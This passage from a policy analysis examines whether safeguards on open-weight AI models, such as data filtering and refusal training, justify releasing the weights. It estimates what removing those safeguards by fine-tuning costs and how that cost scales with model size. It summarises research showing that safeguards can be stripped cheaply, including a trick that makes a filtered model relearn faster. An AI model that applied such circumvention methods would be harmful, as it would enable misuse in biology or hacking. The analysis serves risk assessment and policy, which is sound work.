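Wei Dai also considers a reply attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that solving an obvious problem can build the skills needed for a more obscure one. This reply has some force here, because methods that separate biology from the rest of a model might later separate abilities that no safeguard covers today, which would reduce g as well as h. In the worked example, once g_B exceeds 15, only lowering it can justify releasing B.

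Capability-reducing research therefore counts as differential progress in the direct sense. It also does in practice when developers apply it to models they would have published anyway. When a developer uses it to publish a much stronger model, whether it still counts depends on s and g, and current safeguards are unlikely to reach an s of 87.5% against determined attackers.

### Could safer open models displace more dangerous ones?

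Supporters of wider release also reply that a safer open-weight model may take users away from a more dangerous one. Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese models, including some more dangerous ones, would spread further, and that American companies couldn't prevent this with closed models alone.

The idea has a precedent in *Differential technology development*, a working paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, which observes that some technologies reduce risk by acting as safer substitutes for others. It gives low-emission technologies as a model. A country that builds wind farms, for example, can burn less coal.

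The comparison works well for ordinary users of AI. A company that wants a customer service assistant has no use for knowledge of pathogens, just as a household has no use for the smoke from a power station. If the company builds its product on a filtered model, it is less likely to cause harm by accident. But someone planning an attack wants the dangerous knowledge, and they can ignore the filtered model and download the unfiltered one, which is still available.

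Displacement can be added to the sum. Let D be the harm that B's release prevents by drawing people away from more dangerous models. Publishing B is then worse than publishing A when

(1 − s)h_B + g_B − D > h_A + g_A.

With s at 0.5, D has to exceed 15 units for the release to reduce harm. Suppose a rival open-weight model does 40 units of harm, 30 from determined attackers and 10 from accidents and casual misuse. If half the ordinary users switch to B and then cause no harm, D is only 5. These figures are invented too, but D will tend to be small whenever most of the harm comes from people who choose a model for its dangerous abilities.

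D could be larger if the safer model changed what other developers do. A Chinese company that lost customers to a protected American model might add similar safeguards to keep up, or might no longer be able to afford to publish its best work. It might also release a stronger model sooner, or use the American weights to improve its own. The case for displacement depends heavily on which response is more likely, and that is hard to say.

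Dangerous rival models also affect h and g, which count only the harm a release adds. If an equally capable model with no effective safeguard is already public, both are small for B, and the safeguard does little against attackers, though it may still prevent accidents. The best American open-weight models still trail the best Chinese ones, so an American developer could publish a considerably better model than it does now without giving attackers much they don't already have. That changes once the new model is clearly ahead of every open rival, because attackers would then have a reason to switch to it too.

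## How strong must a claim be before it supports a release, and for how long?

If a new model would give attackers something they can't already get, a safeguard can justify publishing it only if removing the safeguard would cost more than they can afford for as long as the model could help them do harm. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a safeguard that is expensive to remove today may be cheap to remove in three years. On rough assumptions, pretraining data filtering on a small model would have to withstand more than 100 times as much fine-tuning as its developers tested to meet this standard. Nobody has published the measurements needed to judge this for the largest models.

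### The price of undoing a safeguard

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning that took about 17 hours on two processors. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that price the attack would cost about $110, or roughly $200 with preparation and some failed runs. It used more steps and more examples than any attack in the ten earlier papers that O'Brien and colleagues compared it with. Even the heaviest of these attacks would therefore cost far less than a serious attacker could spend.

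Suppose a government wants a safeguard to stay out of reach, for three years, of anyone with $10,000 to spend on computing. The cost of undoing it today must then be at least

C = B · rᵀ,

where B is the attacker's budget, T is the number of years and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If only chips get cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, C is $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If better methods also cut the computing required by a factor of three a year, r is 4.2 and C is about $740,000. A safeguard that costs $200 to undo falls short by a factor of about 137 in the first case and 3,700 in the second.

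Recent estimates suggest that costs may fall faster than this. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the computing a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which raises the $27,000 figure to $33,000. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year. Rental prices are even less predictable. The H100's rent rose 22% in the month before September, but later in the autumn The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A claim that would hold for exactly three years if costs fell smoothly could therefore fail months early.

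Estimates for software vary much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its factor of 60 by tracking the least computing any model has needed to reach each level. With Epoch AI's best guess and its figure for chips, a safeguard would have to cost $33 million to undo today.

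Those software estimates are about training a new model, though, and an attacker who fine-tunes published weights is working with a design that can't change. Better data or better fine-tuning methods could still help, but neither estimate measures how much. The rate for chips is therefore probably a better guide to the cost of undoing a safeguard, and the faster rates to the cost of replacing the whole model. An attacker will choose whichever is cheaper:

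price of the capability = min(cost of undoing the safeguard, cost of training an equivalent model).

The cost of training a similar model from scratch limits what any safeguard can achieve. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. At the same cost per token, training from scratch would cost about $360,000, which is less than the $740,000 required at the faster rate. On those assumptions, even a perfect safeguard couldn't, for three years, keep the capabilities of a model that small out of reach of someone with $10,000.

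The real ceiling may be lower, because an attacker doesn't need everything the original developer taught the model, and distillation can make a replacement cheaper. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of the computing. For large models the ceiling starts higher but falls at the same rate. If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years.

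### Does a larger model resist more?

The $200 figure comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A simple way to relate the two is to assume that the circumvention cost follows a power law,

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where N is the model's number of parameters, C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀, and k measures how quickly the cost grows with size. With C₀ at $200 and N₀ at 7 billion, the k a safeguard needs is ln(C/C₀) ÷ ln(N/N₀). For a model of 700 billion parameters at the slower rate, that is ln(137) ÷ ln(100), or about 1.1.

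A k of 1 is a natural reference point. The compute needed to fine-tune on each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so k equals 1 if a larger model needs the same number of tokens as a small one. The table shows the k needed to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, and what happens if k is 1.

| Parameters | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year | Cost today if k = 1 | Time above $10,000 if k = 1 (slower / faster fall) |
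|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 | $2,000 | Already below |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 | $20,000 | 2.1 years / 6 months |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.8 | 1.4 | $80,000 | 6.2 years / 17 months |

Size alone might therefore protect the very largest models for a while, but not a model of 70 billion parameters. The bottom row may overstate this protection, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so fine-tuning them takes less compute than their total size suggests.

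Glarou and Jaggi provide some of the few measurements relevant to k. At four model sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, they counted how many tokens of medical papers a protected model needed to match an unfiltered one. The last column of the next table is a rough calculation from their smallest and largest models, with compute estimated as tokens multiplied by parameters.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed at 113 million parameters | Tokens needed at 1.03 billion | Implied k |
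|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then knowledge removal (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

If these trends continued, document filtering would last three years only on the 2.8-trillion-parameter model at the slower rate. Even at the faster rate, suppression would come close to what a 700-billion-parameter model needs. This is encouraging because it suggests that the choice of method affects how resistance grows with model size.

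But the trend for suppression is weak evidence about large models. A 700-billion-parameter model is almost 700 times the size of the largest one tested, and Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for that largest test model. On medical exam questions, suppression had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer attack. Even the most resistant model caught up after fine-tuning on only 0.01% as many tokens as its original training used, and that fine-tuning would cost well under a dollar.

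The target in this test also gets harder to reach as models grow, because a larger unfiltered model contains more medical knowledge. A real attacker needs the same amount of help whatever the model's size, and a larger model might provide it after less fine-tuning. If so, the k that matters for misuse is lower than the table suggests.

Rathi and Radford found a less favorable trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing used to train them. Both trends can hold at once. Developers commonly train a larger model on proportionally more text, so training computing grows with the square of model size, and a safeguard needs a k of 2 for the computing required to undo it to remain a constant share of that total. None of the four safeguards in the table reached 2. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its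 safeguard takes more computing to undo on a larger model, even though this is a smaller share of the computing used to train that model.

Refusal training seems no more resistant to tampering in larger models, since the ones that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as easy to tamper with as the small models.

### Why $200 may be the wrong starting point

An outside test in October 2026 casts doubt on what the original experiment measured. Rosati and colleagues took O'Brien and colleagues' published models and made an inexpensive change to the filtered one that left its answers the same. After they trained the changed model on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. On questions held back from training, the changed model scored 54.0%, closing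 more than half of the original gap between 45.3% and 60.0%.

Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model look resistant. After a similar change, it typically took 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% on the training questions, while the original filtered model took 150. A developer could therefore raise the number of steps a model withstands without removing any knowledge from it. They also prove that removing information, however much, can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because a model can contain none of it and still learn it in one step.

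Their experiment means that the $200 figure could be too high for an attacker who prepares the model first. The figure could also be too low for one who repeats the original 10,000-step attack, since the filtered models were still resistant when that attack ended. The experiment was short, with three runs of each version, and didn't repeat that attack, so it doesn't establish a new price or show that filtering is useless.

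Computing is also only part of the circumvention cost. An attacker needs suitable data and someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, and for a small model that person's time could easily cost more than $200. AI agents are reducing this expense. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already a capable engineering assistant, and anyone who downloads it can use it to work on another model. Such assistants are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three a year. A developer that relies partly on attackers' lack of expertise should expect that part of its protection to shrink fastest.

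A lack of training data may be a more durable obstacle. Agents can collect and sort public data, but they can't easily supply laboratory experience that nobody has written down. Safeguards should therefore work better in subjects where good training material is scarce. This probably helps little with hacking, because code and descriptions of past flaws are plentiful.

The $10,000 budget is also arbitrary. A group that can pay for a laboratory, materials and skilled staff to make a biological weapon would hardly give up over another $10,000, and someone with only a few hundred dollars may be unable to carry out the rest of the plan anyway. The cost of computing stops only people who could afford everything else but not the computing. It probably matters more in hacking, where an attacker has few other costs.

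One group can pay to remove a safeguard and share the resulting model, so a claim should cover attacks with the budget of the richest group likely to do this. Such sharing is already common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### What a release case should contain

A developer making a case for release should name the attacker it has in mind, including their budget, skills and access to data. The formula for the required cost can then be turned around to give the time that a tested safeguard buys:

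T = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r).

OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars of computing when it tested gpt-oss. A safeguard that withstood an attack on that budget would withstand a $100,000 attack for 6.8 years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, or for 1.6 years if they fall by a factor of 4.2. A safeguard tested with only $200 gives no assurance against a $10,000 attacker even on the day of release. These calculations cover only the attacks that the testers tried, so a new attack could end the protection at any time.

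Before release, people outside the company should do some of the harmful fine-tuning. They should have the full weights, a budget close to the stated attacker's, and freedom to choose their attacks. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. Given the results of Rosati and colleagues, testers should also check whether an inexpensive change to the model makes it learn faster.

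The case should include results for the same model without the safeguard, fine-tuned with equal effort. If both versions score low, the model is weak, and the developer has learned nothing about the safeguard. If the unprotected version scores high and the protected one scores low, the safeguard is probably responsible. This comparison is expensive for filtering because the developer has to train a second, unfiltered model. A developer could instead compare pairs of smaller models and look for a trend, or use removable modules, which produce both versions in one training run.

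Staged access can provide evidence that laboratory tests miss. A company can begin with a monitored service, let users fine-tune the model through it, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them. The fine-tuning stage is especially useful. Casper and colleagues point out that a company using it to prepare for an open release would usually not restrict what users train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise their data. The company would allow some real misuse to study it, but it could still close accounts and cancel the release.

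More elaborate forms of partial access aren't ready for this purpose. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own servers while users run the rest, but constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. Tying a model to secure hardware requires specialized equipment. Encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues.

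A release case also needs a date after which the claim lapses. Copies of the model will still be in use then, so the developer has to explain before publication why the world can cope once the safeguard no longer works. If nobody expects adequate defenses by that time, the safeguard only postpones the harm. For hacking, the developer might argue that the model will by then have helped defenders fix the flaws it can find. For biology, it might argue that governments will have better screening of DNA orders or stocks of vaccines.

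Postponement can still be very valuable. In the earlier example, a safeguard had to prevent 87.5% of the harm in its field to make up for a stronger release. If harm would otherwise be spread evenly over two years, a perfect safeguard would have to last 21 months to do this. At the faster rate and with k at 1, the safeguard on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would last 17 months.

After the claim's date passes, a company shouldn't cite the old result to justify publishing a stronger version, and a regulator shouldn't assume that the original model is still protected. Outside testers could repeat the attacks each year at current prices and publish an earlier date if the safeguard is weakening faster than expected. Hosts could then stop promoting the model, and defenders would have some warning.

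### How small increases add up

Many arguments for release rest on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of its public rivals. This comparison is sensible for a single decision, but it becomes a problem when companies repeat it and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the most dangerous public model scores 40 on a test of harmful capability, experts consider 60 a serious threat, and a rule allows each new model to exceed the best existing one by up to 5 points. After n releases, the highest permitted score is

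40 + 5n.

The figure reaches 60 after four releases and 65 after a fifth, even though every company truthfully reported a small increase. If several companies each publish a few models a year, this could happen in less than a year.

Moonshot's exploit test shows how quickly a baseline can change. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 had three months earlier, but it did not raise the best open-weight score, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had already scored slightly higher.

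Testing errors can raise the baseline even under a rule that permits no increase. If a test has a 4-point margin of error, a model that is 4 points more dangerous than its rivals may look the same as them, and the next company can repeat the error from that higher baseline. A careful rule would require a new model to score below the existing one by at least the margin of error. Testers would also have to fine-tune rival models as thoroughly as the new one, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. A company that tested its own model less thoroughly than rival models would make its own look safer than it is.

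Safeguards that weaken over time also raise the baseline for judging later releases. Suppose a company justifies releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that removing its safeguard would cost $30,000. Three years later, removal costs a few thousand dollars, so the model's dangerous capability counts as something people can already obtain. Another company can then release an equally dangerous model with no safeguard and correctly report that it adds very little.

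A fixed ceiling would stop this. Regulators could set a level of dangerous capability, measured after tampering, that no release may exceed without strong evidence for its safeguard, however capable rival models are. But if a company outside the rules publishes a model above the ceiling, holding back a slightly weaker one deprives honest users of its benefits and protects almost nobody.

A reasonable compromise is to allow small increases below the ceiling, and to allow a release above it only if the release adds nothing measurable to what an already public model provides. Companies that follow this rule can't raise the baseline past the ceiling, though others still can. Regulators would also have to keep a public record of the total increase since a fixed date, because no single company's report would show it.

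### The burden on small developers and the limits of compliance

Thorough tampering tests are expensive. Hossain and colleagues ran 360 trials for each model, all much smaller than the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models. At $200 per trial, 360 trials on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $72,000, more than many university groups and small companies could pay. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters (k = 1), the same tests on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would cost about $29 million. A strict rule could leave open-weight development to a few large companies, which would weaken one of the main reasons for it.

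Most small developers shouldn't need the full program. If a model's dangerous capabilities remain well below those of the best public models even after some determined fine-tuning, a modest comparison is enough, and expensive tests of its safeguard would add little. Shared tools also reduce the cost. Hossain and colleagues have published tools that let a developer start the whole set of attacks and evaluations with a single script. Governments could pay for outside testing where a model might exceed the baseline, since the public gets much of the benefit.

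Exemptions should depend on what a model can do after fine-tuning, rather than only on the company's revenue or the computing it used. A small laboratory could build a specialized biology model that is more dangerous in its field than a much larger chatbot, so even small developers would have to run some tests.

The objection that standards bind only those who comply is harder to answer. If careful companies wait for outside tests while others release their models immediately, users may move to the less careful companies, and attackers can use those companies' models anyway. The compromise on the ceiling partly protects careful companies, because it lets them match what is already public. But it also lets the least careful company able to train a leading model determine how soon the others can release comparable ones.

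How much this weakens the standard depends on how many such companies there are. Few developers still have the resources to train a frontier model, so an agreement among them, or pressure from their governments, could delay the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold. The delay would be shorter for smaller models. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold each year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $100,000 in three years, and far more developers would then have to agree.
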